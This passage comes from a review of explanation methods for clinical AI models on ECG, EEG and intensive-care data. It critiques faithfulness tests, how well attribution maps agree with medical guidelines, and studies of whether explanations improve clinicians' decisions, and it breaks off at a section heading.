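Adding noise to the samples SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the networks' performance to chance, while adding it to Grad-CAM's top samples barely lowered it. Arends and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's maps are weakly connected to what the networks use. They are probably right, but two features of the test exaggerate the gap. First, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient highlight the samples where a small change in voltage most affects the network's score, and the test adds noise to exactly those samples. Second, Grad-CAM usually assigns all leads the same importance at a given moment, so its top 30% covers the same third or so of the heartbeat in every lead and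 leaves the rest of the beat untouched. They also report no result for a random ranking, so it's unclear how much of each drop came from the noise alone.

The plain gradient's good result conflicts with *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects*, which found that the gradient's rankings were often no better than random. The order of deletion may explain the difference. Arends and colleagues ranked samples by the absolute size of their attributions. A ranking from the most positive to the most negative would put samples with strongly negative gradients last, although the network is as sensitive to them as to samples with strongly positive gradients.

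In a published reply, *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) accept the study's conclusions but list its limits. The data came from one hospital, all the networks had the same architecture, the researchers tuned the methods' settings by rule of thumb, and nobody repeated the tests on outside data. The instability could therefore come partly from the dataset or the network design. Bhardwaj and colleagues call for the same tests on transformers and for studies of how the maps affect doctors' decisions.

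Arends and colleagues used a single architecture so that differences between designs would not confuse the comparison. This is a serious limitation because Ismail and colleagues found that the type of network mattered more than the attribution method. The rankings in the table may not hold for a transformer. They also do not cover explanations of rhythm, because each ECG was condensed into one representative beat.

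### Six methods on hospital records

Fan and colleagues, also in March 2026, did vary the architecture. They used MIMIC-IV records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. For each task, they trained a transformer, the recurrent network StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. In the resulting nine settings, they compared six explanation methods and a random ranking on about 1,000 patient samples per task. Gradient-weighted attention, the method of Chefer and colleagues, applies only to the six settings whose models use attention.

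The table counts the settings in which each method had a better combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. GIM is a gradient method designed for language models, where later parts of a network can compensate for a change in earlier ones.

| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
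| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues rank gradient-weighted attention and Integrated Gradients as the most faithful methods and call DeepLIFT, GIM and LIME unreliable. The win counts support calling those three unreliable better than they support placing gradient-weighted attention above Integrated Gradients. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a method would have a 25% chance of winning at least six of nine, so the records of DeepLIFT and LIME are compatible with useless rankings. The chance of winning all nine would be only 0.2%. But the chance of winning at least four of six would be 34%, so the lead of gradient-weighted attention over Integrated Gradients is very uncertain. The counts also don't show how large each win was.

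DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking only on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that its layer-by-layer calculation is poorly suited to the way attention compensates for changes. LIME was also at a disadvantage because it was given only 200 altered copies of each record, too few for a linear fit when a record has more than 200 codes and test results.

The estimates of computing time are clearer. Explaining the predictions of death for all 137,778 patients would take about 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend against KernelSHAP and LIME for deep clinical models. That advice is sound for auditing a whole hospital population, but computing time matters less at the bedside, since 300 hours for 137,778 patients is about eight seconds per patient.

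One of the nine models, the transformer that predicted length of stay, was poorly trained, with an accuracy of 0.24 compared with 0.59 for StageNet. Fan and colleagues call this setting the only exception to the strong results of gradient-weighted attention and attribute it to poor training, although Integrated Gradients outperformed the method in two settings. Poor training may explain the exception, but an explanation method should describe a bad model as faithfully as a good one, and developers most need explanations when a model performs badly.

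The ketoacidosis models had an accuracy above 0.99 because the condition is rare, but their area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.08 to 0.11. In a random sample of about 1,000 records, they would predict no ketoacidosis for nearly all patients. Comprehensiveness would then mostly measure whether deleting codes and test results lowers the models' confidence in that prediction. It would show little about whether the explanations identify what raises the predicted risk for the few patients who are in danger.

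## Agreement of explanations with medical knowledge

Researchers can easily compare a heatmap with a textbook because they need only the heatmap and someone who can read the recording. They don't have to run the model again, as they do for deletion and randomisation tests.

### A few heatmaps judged by eye

*Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2026) shows how explanations are usually checked against medical knowledge. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles activates part of the ventricles early, which gives the QRS complex on the ECG a slurred start called a delta wave. The researchers simulated 8,842 ECGs with a computer model of one healthy person's heart, placing the extra connection at a different site each time. A convolutional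 network identified with 94% accuracy which of 24 regions held the connection.

Ragonesi and colleagues computed maps with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and inspected representative examples. All three methods consistently highlighted the QRS complex and the delta wave. The maps could hardly have highlighted any other part of the heartbeat, because the network's input was a 200-millisecond window chosen to cover the QRS complex. Ragonesi and colleagues nevertheless take this result as confirmation that the network relied on physiologically meaningful patterns.

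Within that window, the maps did not always match the rules cardiologists use. Some gave little weight to a delta wave that is important in those rules, and some marked irregularities in the QRS complex that the rules do not use. Ragonesi and colleagues instead compared these maps with the simulated spread of the electrical impulse. A highlight at the start of the QRS complex was consistent with a connection that joined the normal wave of activation, and a broad highlight over several leads was consistent with one that did not. Accepting a map when either the diagnostic rules or the simulation can justify it introduces confirmation bias, because few maps will count as wrong.

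The choice of predictions and method also favoured agreement with medical knowledge. Ragonesi and colleagues examined only correct predictions, and they used the absolute values of Guided Grad-CAM because an earlier study had found that these matched the features experts consider relevant. However, of the 12 methods Arends and colleagues compared, Guided Grad-CAM gave the least consistent explanations across retrained networks. The person who inspected the maps had generated the data, and the cardiologist who reviewed them was a co-author. Ragonesi and colleagues did run standard sanity checks, and they call their findings preliminary.

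Hand-picking examples for a figure can make even useless maps look good. If the medically relevant region fills a third of the heartbeat, a single bright spot placed at random will fall inside it a third of the time. A researcher who looks through 20 such maps can expect to find six or seven that seem sensible, which is more than most figures show.

Studies of brain recordings have the same problem. *Micro SleepNet*, which presents a model that identifies sleep stages from EEG, shows heatmaps of correctly classified recordings. For the waking state, the heatmap highlights most of the alpha rhythm, which the paper calls highly consistent with human experts. But experts score a recording as awake when alpha rhythm fills more than half of it, so a random highlight would also land on alpha rhythm more than half the time. *CLSP-REQA* (2026), which presents a seizure prediction system, bases its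 comparison on one patient and describes that patient's two highest-scoring channels as consistent with known seizure pathways.

A match between an explanation and medical knowledge is weaker evidence when more locations count as correct. For one abnormal recording, *EEG-Xplain* (2026) compares the top five channels with eight that it treats as clinically relevant. If the recording had 23 channels, five picked at random would include at least one of the eight 91% of the time.

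### Comparing many maps with guidelines

Gumpfer and colleagues measured how well explanations agree with medical knowledge instead of judging this by inspection. They applied 13 gradient-based methods to four networks. Each network was trained to detect one condition, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. Two cardiologists used clinical guidelines to define where in the heartbeat the evidence for each condition should lie: the PR interval for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischaemia, and the QRS complex for right and left bundle branch block.

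Coverage is the share of a method's positive attribution that falls in the chosen region, added up over all heartbeats and leads:

$$\text{Cov} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\,R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}$$

Here $R^+_{b,l,t}$ is the positive attribution in beat $b$, lead $l$ and time step $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. A larger region collects more attribution by chance, so Gumpfer and colleagues also scored maps of random numbers and rescaled the results:

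$$\text{NCov} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Cov} - \text{Cov}_{\text{random}}}{100 - \text{Cov}_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 0% means no better than chance, and 100% means that all the attribution falls in the region. For ischaemia, random maps had a coverage of 38.1%. LRP with the ε rule placed 4.6% of its attribution in the ST region, which gives a score of (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or about −54%, close to the lowest possible score of about −62%. With the SIGN correction, the same method reached a coverage of 63.8%, which gives a score of about 41.5%.

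The table shows normalised coverage for eight of the methods and for the ECG itself, used as a map. The second column gives the average rank correlation between attribution size and signal height.

| Map | Correlation with signal height | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
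| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
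| The ECG itself | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Only the three SIGN variants and gradient times input stayed above chance on all four conditions. Gumpfer and colleagues rank the methods by their worst condition, because a hospital would choose one method and use it for whatever condition a patient has. Ranking by average can hide a failure on one condition. DeepSHAP, for example, ranked sixth by average but second to last by worst condition.

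Integrated Gradients followed the signal's height more closely than any other method. Methods that include the height as a factor did well on bundle branch block, where the evidence is in the tall QRS complex, but mostly did badly on ischaemia.

However, the height of the signal explains only part of these results. The plain gradient hardly followed height but still fell below chance on ischaemia, while gradient times input followed it closely and stayed above chance. The ECG itself, which is only height, had a coverage of 35.1% in the ST region, compared with 4.6% for LRP-ε. Gumpfer and colleagues suspect that subtracting a baseline does more harm than multiplying by the input. The choice of ε may also matter. LRP with a very small ε often gives nearly the same map as gradient times input, but Gumpfer and colleagues used a larger value, half a standard deviation.

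In the last row of the table, the ECG itself scored 42.3% for right bundle branch block, ahead of SmoothGrad × SIGN, although it contains no information about the network. A good score may therefore mean little. This casts doubt on a common kind of evidence, the share of attribution that falls on the part of the ECG clinicians would expect. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex and says that this matches clinical expectations. In Gumpfer and colleagues' recordings of right bundle branch block, using the raw ECG as the attribution put 60.7% there. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the height of the signal alone could produce a figure of that size.

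The count of nine methods below chance depends on the chance levels, which look too high. The PR interval, the QRS complex and the ST segment are separate parts of the heartbeat, so their chance levels should add up to less than 100%. Instead, they are 34.0%, 31.9% and 38.1%, which add up to 104% even without the T wave. The regions may be wider than their definitions suggest. If the chance level for the ST segment were 15%, only LRP-ε and DeepSHAP would fall below it for ischaemia. The ranking of methods within each condition would not change, and it also held when Gumpfer and colleagues moved the edges of the regions by up to ten of the 500 time steps.

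Coverage measures only which part of the heartbeat the attribution falls on. A map gets full credit for marking the right moment in a lead that is useless for the diagnosis. It also gets full credit for marking only the R peak in bundle branch block, although cardiologists recognise the condition by the shape of the whole QRS complex. The four networks share one architecture, and none of the four conditions depends on rhythm.

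Gumpfer and colleagues argue that the two methods cannot describe the model equally well, because they give 4.6% and 63.8% on the same recordings. But LRP measures contribution, while SIGN comes closer to measuring sensitivity, so both maps could be accurate, although only the SIGN map would direct a cardiologist to the ST segment.

### Regions marked by experts

Guidelines describe a typical patient, but experts can mark the evidence in each recording, as they did for *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026). CineECG converts a twelve-lead ECG into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart, showing where the electrical activity is at each moment. Dobiczek and colleagues trained one network on ordinary ECGs and another on CineECG paths to separate normal from abnormal recordings.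 The network trained on ordinary ECGs was more accurate (83% compared with 79%), so the researchers added up its attributions over the twelve leads at each moment and coloured the CineECG path with the totals.

Two experts marked the important intervals in 20 recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the diagnosis or the network's prediction. The Dice score measures the overlap between the experts' marks $A$ and the highlighted part of the map $B$:

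$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If two intervals each cover 100 milliseconds and share 50, the score is 0.5. Integrated Gradients scored 0.56 when mapped onto the CineECG path and 0.47 on the ordinary ECG. Attributions from the network trained directly on CineECG scored 0.49.

These scores are hard to judge without a chance level. Each recording was 400 milliseconds long. If the experts marked 156 milliseconds, a map that highlighted the entire recording would get a Dice score of 2 × 156 / (156 + 400), or 0.56. Dobiczek and colleagues also used the same 20 recordings to choose the attribution method, the processing of its scores and the highlighting threshold. The threshold could go down to zero, which highlights nearly everything, so a poor map could still get a respectable score. On the ordinary ECG, the attributions from LIME and KernelSHAP had almost no rank correlation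 with the experts' marks, yet one of them reached a Dice score of 0.42.

The advantage of CineECG is also uncertain because the experts marked the ECG and the CineECG path separately, so the two scores use different reference marks. If the experts marked longer intervals on the path, its score could rise without any improvement in the map.

The mapped attributions matched the experts better when the network's prediction disagreed with the diagnosis (0.57) than when it agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the map can find the right part of the heartbeat even when the classification fails, and suggest using it for debugging. With so few recordings, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it is as much a warning as a success, because a map of a mistaken prediction should help show what misled the network, and a doctor who sees the correct region highlighted may be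 more inclined to believe the wrong answer.

They also say that the continuous path masks places where the attributions collapse, such as where the ECG crosses the zero line. This makes the picture easier to read but hides a fault in the explanation.

*EEG-PRISM* (2026) makes a similar comparison for seizures. It converts Integrated Gradients attributions into scores for 5,524 locations in the brain and adds up the positive scores in each of five large regions. It then compares the region with the highest total for the first 30 seconds of a seizure with the place where the clinical report says the seizure began. If the five regions were equally common, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The central region caused the most confusion, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of locating deep activity from the scalp.

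*EEG-PRISM* also compares the frequencies that its maps highlight with those mentioned in the reports. It bases its finding of agreement on the 43% of reports that mention abnormal activity in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 Hz) and the 35% that also mention the slower delta band. More than half of the reports therefore do not mention abnormal theta activity.

Short events in long recordings are a much harder test. *EEG-Video-R1* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning and cites times and scalp regions as evidence. In one 17.7-minute recording, it correctly cited a 12-second seizure, which took up about 1% of the recording, so a random guess would almost certainly have missed it. An EEG expert also reviewed the reasoning for 25 recordings and found, for example, that the model had assigned an eye-movement artefact to the wrong part of the scalp. However, these times and regions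 are part of the model's written answer, so they can be correct even if something else in the recording determined the prediction.

### A shortcut in the right place

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut when it lies in an obviously irrelevant part of the input. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes chest X-ray models for covid-19 that relied on areas outside the lungs, including the marker for a portable machine, which staff tend to use for sicker patients. It concludes that saliency maps are better at showing that a model focuses on the wrong area than at explaining the model.

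The opposite inference, that a sensible focus means a sound model, is much weaker. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence*, which classifies fast rhythms that arise in the atria, reports that its maps highlighted atrial activity and not the QRS complex, and says this gives greater confidence that doctors could use the model. The maps make it less likely that the network relied on the QRS complex, but they don't show which property of the atrial activity it used. They also don't show whether that property would be as informative elsewhere, since all the recordings came from one centre with one recording system.

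A network can rely on a shortcut in the same part of the ECG that shows the disease. Suppose one hospital treats most of the heart attacks in a dataset, and its machines filter out slow drift so strongly that they slightly distort the ST segment. A network could learn to recognise the distortion instead of the heart attack. A faithful map would highlight the ST segment, score highly when compared with guidelines, and win a cardiologist's approval. Testing the network on patients without heart attacks from the same hospital would reveal the fault. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* notes more generally that a highlighted segment does not prove that a model relies on known physiology, and warns that an appealing heatmap may lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification.

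This also limits how researchers should use the ranking by Gumpfer and colleagues, who recommend the SIGN variants for clinical use because those maps match the guidelines more reliably. But a method that tended to highlight the guideline region whatever the network had learned would also score well, and it would never reveal a faulty network. A ranking by plausibility can't distinguish such a method from one that accurately describes a sound network.

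### Maps read as discoveries

When a map conflicts with medical knowledge, the network may be using a shortcut, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may have found something that doctors have missed. Researchers sometimes prefer the last possibility. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest that their results may reveal limitations in the current rules for locating the extra connection. *Diagnostic and prognostic EEG analysis of critically ill patients* says that Grad-CAM lets neurologists verify that a network uses legitimate features of the EEG, and that it may also help to discover new ones. Each use is reasonable on its own, but if researchers treat familiar patterns as confirmation and unfamiliar ones as discoveries, no map can count as evidence against the network.

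*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* used a version of Grad-CAM to explain a network that distinguished men's from women's ECGs with over 90% accuracy. The paper concludes from the resulting maps that the downward slope of the R wave is a crucial feature. That slope lasts only a few tens of milliseconds, while one position in a Grad-CAM map often covers 64 milliseconds or more. Unless the network's late layers have unusually fine time resolution, such a map can locate the QRS complex but not one side of the R wave.

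Berger, Preuer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms*, are more cautious. They trained a transformer to estimate age on 435,203 ECGs from 11 public datasets. In a separate Austrian study of 14,462 people, its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with actual age and an average error of 7.9 years. They then averaged the absolute gradient over each part of the heartbeat:

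| Part of the heartbeat | Average absolute gradient |
|---|---|
| P wave | 0.127 |
| Flat stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex | 0.133 |
| QRS complex | 0.081 |
| ST segment | 0.070 |
| T wave | 0.063 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that the P wave, especially in lead V1 on the front of the chest, contributes most to the prediction. They connect this with known changes in the atria as people age, so the finding partly agrees with established medical knowledge. Their suggestion that these atrial changes matter more to the prediction than changes in the ventricles do is new, and they present their interpretation as a hypothesis that needs further investigation.

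That order of importance depends on the method, because the plain gradient doesn't account for the height of the waves. Multiplying the gradients by typical heights, 0.15 mV for the P wave and 1 mV for the QRS complex, gives about 0.019 and 0.081, so the QRS complex would appear about four times as important. This calculation is crude because the researchers rescaled every lead before training, but it shows that a different standard method could have led them to focus on the ventricles.

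The analysis also left out 17.6% of the recordings, mostly because the software could not reliably separate the waves. Abnormal rhythms were more common among these recordings, so the results mainly describe hearts with a clear P wave. The pattern was similar in all 11 datasets, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. It could still be an artefact of the gradient method, which was the same in every dataset. Berger and colleagues urge caution, citing the finding by Arends and colleagues that some maps stay partly the same when the network is randomised.

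Evidence from other methods supports part of the hypothesis. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, compressed ECGs into a small set of adjustable features and modelled how these change with age. Older age was associated with a longer PR interval, which is consistent with an effect in the atria or in conduction to the ventricles. It was also associated with a lower and wider QRS complex, a longer QT interval, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity, and changes in the ST segment and T wave. Berger and colleagues' network could therefore have used many signs of age outside the P wave, but these results do not show which signs it did use.

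Berger and colleagues suggest removing features, generating counterfactuals and repeating the analysis with other attribution methods. Another check is to test the network on patients with atrial fibrillation, which abolishes the P wave. If the network's error were no larger in these patients than in others of the same age, the P wave could not be essential to its estimates, however strongly the maps highlight it.

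## Whether explanations help clinicians

Only studies with clinicians can show whether an explanation is useful. Asking clinicians what they want gives the weakest evidence, and asking them to rate actual explanations is somewhat better. Recording their decisions about simulated or past patients is better still, and following decisions in real care is best. Any of these studies can isolate the effect of an explanation only by comparing a prediction alone with the same prediction plus the explanation, and few make that comparison.

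### What clinicians ask for

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians who read ECGs. Most distrusted the diagnoses that ECG machines already print. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a heart attack that the doctor couldn't see on the trace. The clinicians were more hopeful about future AI, and most did not mind whether they could follow its reasoning as long as it was accurate. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because the work was already overwhelming. A few valued explanations, partly as a way to learn an algorithm's weaknesses.

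This indifference depends on how the interviewers defined explainability. They defined it as the ability to understand every step by which an algorithm produces its output, which no attribution map offers. The clinicians did like a picture that coloured the ECG according to the length of the QT interval, but it came from a rule-based method that the interviewers' own team had developed. One trainee said that highlighting part of the trace "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which is worrying because it would add weight to a wrong conclusion too. Several clinicians feared over-reliance and a loss of skill. They were unsure whether patients would want explanations, and Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues did not interview any patients.

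In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. Most preferred a SHAP chart because it was easy to read. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions but had reservations about using them to choose treatment, and they found the rules produced by a method called Anchors too superficial. Because the prediction was the same each time, these preferences reflect differences between the explanations. But everyone judged a single standardised case, and nobody saw the prediction without an explanation.

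### Ratings and reported trust

Clinicians gave ECG heatmaps a lukewarm average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3 in a 2024 study by Riek and colleagues. Written reports did much better. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac arrhythmia monitoring* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heartbeats from 40 measured features and uses a language model to turn the SHAP scores into text. Eleven of the 12 cardiologists surveyed reported more trust in the system.

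The two results measure different things, and neither shows whether diagnosis improved. The cardiologists' trust was in the whole system, so it may partly reflect the detector's accuracy or, as with the texts based on sparse-autoencoder concepts, the language model's wording.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. In this study, 24 intensive-care clinicians made decisions with AI treatment advice about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Haas and colleagues, the clinicians rated the advice as more useful and felt more confident when it came with an explanation of the features behind it. They often weighed the advice and followed only part of it. Haas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations improve clinical performance and decision quality, but the effect they describe is on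 ratings and confidence.

### Decisions with a complete system

Barnett and colleagues report the largest improvement in decisions. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart, once with the prototype model and once without. Their average accuracy rose from 47% without the model to 71% with it, and each improved by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice can't explain all of this, because the three who used the model in the first round still did 20 points better with it than without it. The five who used it in the second round gained 27 points on average.

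The display showed a matching prototype next to a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each class. A participant could have copied the tallest bar without looking at the prototype, and the study had no group that saw only the bars. One participant found the probabilities useful, while another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs, which hints that participants may have relied on the bars. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%, but it would also rise if they were copying the same answers. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. Those are probably easier for the model too, so the participants may have seen few wrong predictions.

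*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) tested a system called Prescience, which warns that a patient's blood oxygen may fall to 92% or lower. Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. For some cases they saw only the patient's data, and for others they also saw Prescience's estimate and the factors behind it.

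| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone (AUROC) | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists would have done better by copying Prescience's estimate. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the anaesthetists departed from it, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them catch the system's mistakes, the anaesthetists using Prescience should have outperformed Prescience alone. Since the estimate and its explanation always appeared together, the estimate may account for all of the anaesthetists' improvement.

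*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and tests a system called AICare. AICare predicts deaths within a year among patients on dialysis and preterm births among women expecting more than one baby. It plots the risk at each visit as a curve, uses attention to list the most important variables, and adds a summary written by a language model. Thirteen participants from nephrology (kidney medicine) and three from obstetrics assessed five cases with AICare and five with a plain digital record.

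With AICare, the clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale and their perceived workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100, both statistically significant changes. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy for only eight of the nephrology participants. It rose from 62.5% (25 of 40 answers correct) to 72.5% (29 of 40), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The model on its own was right in eight of the ten cases. Zhu and colleagues see it as an advantage that clinicians can "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy", but clinicians whose confidence doesn't depend on whether the model is right are at greater risk of accepting its mistakes.

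Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the senior participants and fell from 73% to 60% among the juniors. The juniors' fall amounts to two answers out of 15, so it is only weak evidence that beginners lean on the system too heavily. It's also unclear who counted as junior. The results include three juniors among the eight participants, but only one person in the paper's list of participants meets its definition of five years' experience or less.

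The AICare comparison changed the prediction, the explanation, the charts and the written summary all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included wrong predictions in two of the ten nephrology cases, but each participant would have seen about one of these while using AICare. The main results don't report those decisions separately. In one instance, the written summary flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value was zero. A chief physician noticed and said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. The mistake was in the language model's text and doesn't show that the predicted risk was wrong.

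### Treatment advice in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of explanations separately from that of advice. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for 16 sepsis patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a list of the variables that most influenced it.

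Adding an explanation to AI advice did not measurably increase its influence on what doctors prescribed. The advice alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, compared with 85 ml an hour when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that the explanation, a simple list of variables, was not persuasive. Some doctors commented that the variables listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

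Senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 out of 5 on average, and doctors in training at 2.22, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. This casts doubt on surveys like that of the 12 cardiologists, although following advice closely is not the same as using it well. Sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured how much prescriptions changed, not whether they improved.

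Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured quality by having five experts rate every possible treatment in advance. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases each, with advice on all but one, and randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. The advice came from a real model that had done well on sepsis patients overall but worse on complex ones, so much of the advice was poor.

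| Advice shown | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not make significantly better decisions with any kind of advice than without it. Their decisions were significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. This surprised Sivaraman and colleagues, who had expected less directive advice to leave physicians more room to think. Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different use of vasopressors. But they also shifted towards the exact treatment recommended, and this shift was about as large for poor recommendations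 as for good ones.

The experiment tested the format of the advice and did not compare the same advice with and without an explanation. It still suggests that extra information can distract. Several physicians found it confusing to see different options with similar support. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. Some of the benefit of any display may therefore come from prompting a second look, which could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

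More realistic simulations have used deliberately unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed for six simulated patients before and after seeing what an AI system suggested. They changed the prescription in 105 of 228 cases (46%). The advice was unsafe for two of the six patients, and most physicians promptly rejected it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* also used six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin in the bed and an experimenter playing the nurse. In a pilot, 93% of doctors' judgements agreed with the researchers' labels of "safe" and "unsafe". The labels were therefore reliable, but doctors could also recognise the unsafe advice without an explanation, and a real model's mistakes may be much harder to spot.

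### Decisions in real care

Predictions from a physiological signal can change what happens to patients. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of a system that uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to warn of low blood pressure during surgery. The median patient spent 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when staff had the warnings and 32.7 minutes under standard care. The trial compared a warning with no warning, so it provides no evidence about explanations.

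*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed work up to March 2026 and found that SHAP was the dominant method in anaesthesia, but that the field had no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

### Trust should fall when the model is wrong

Many of these studies count greater trust or confidence as a success, but it is one only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only the prediction accept 80% of its correct diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. An explanation that is merely persuasive raises both rates to 95%. An explanation that helps doctors tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones raises acceptance of the correct ones to 90% and lowers acceptance of the wrong ones to 40%.

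| What doctors see | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | All predictions accepted | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| With the persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| With the discriminating explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |

Doctors surveyed about trust would probably rate the persuasive explanation higher. The discriminating explanation leads to the most correct diagnoses, but doctors accept the same number of predictions as they did without it. Nagendran and colleagues measured only how far advice moved decisions on average, and an experiment like that could miss this benefit entirely.

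Gains in accuracy can also mislead. The persuasive explanation adds nine correct diagnoses only because this model is right more often than the doctors who overrule it. The improvements that Barnett and colleagues and Lundberg and colleagues report could have the same cause, if clinicians deferred to a model that was better than they were.

There is some evidence that real explanations can be persuasive in this sense. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only a model's output, but overruled the model's mistakes less often. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of advice on psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite a non-medical experiment in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's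 quality.

An explanation can lower trust in a wrong prediction only if it is faithful and the reader can recognise what went wrong. A cardiologist would probably object to a map that highlights noise, but not to one that highlights an ST segment the network has misread.

### A reader trial that could settle the question

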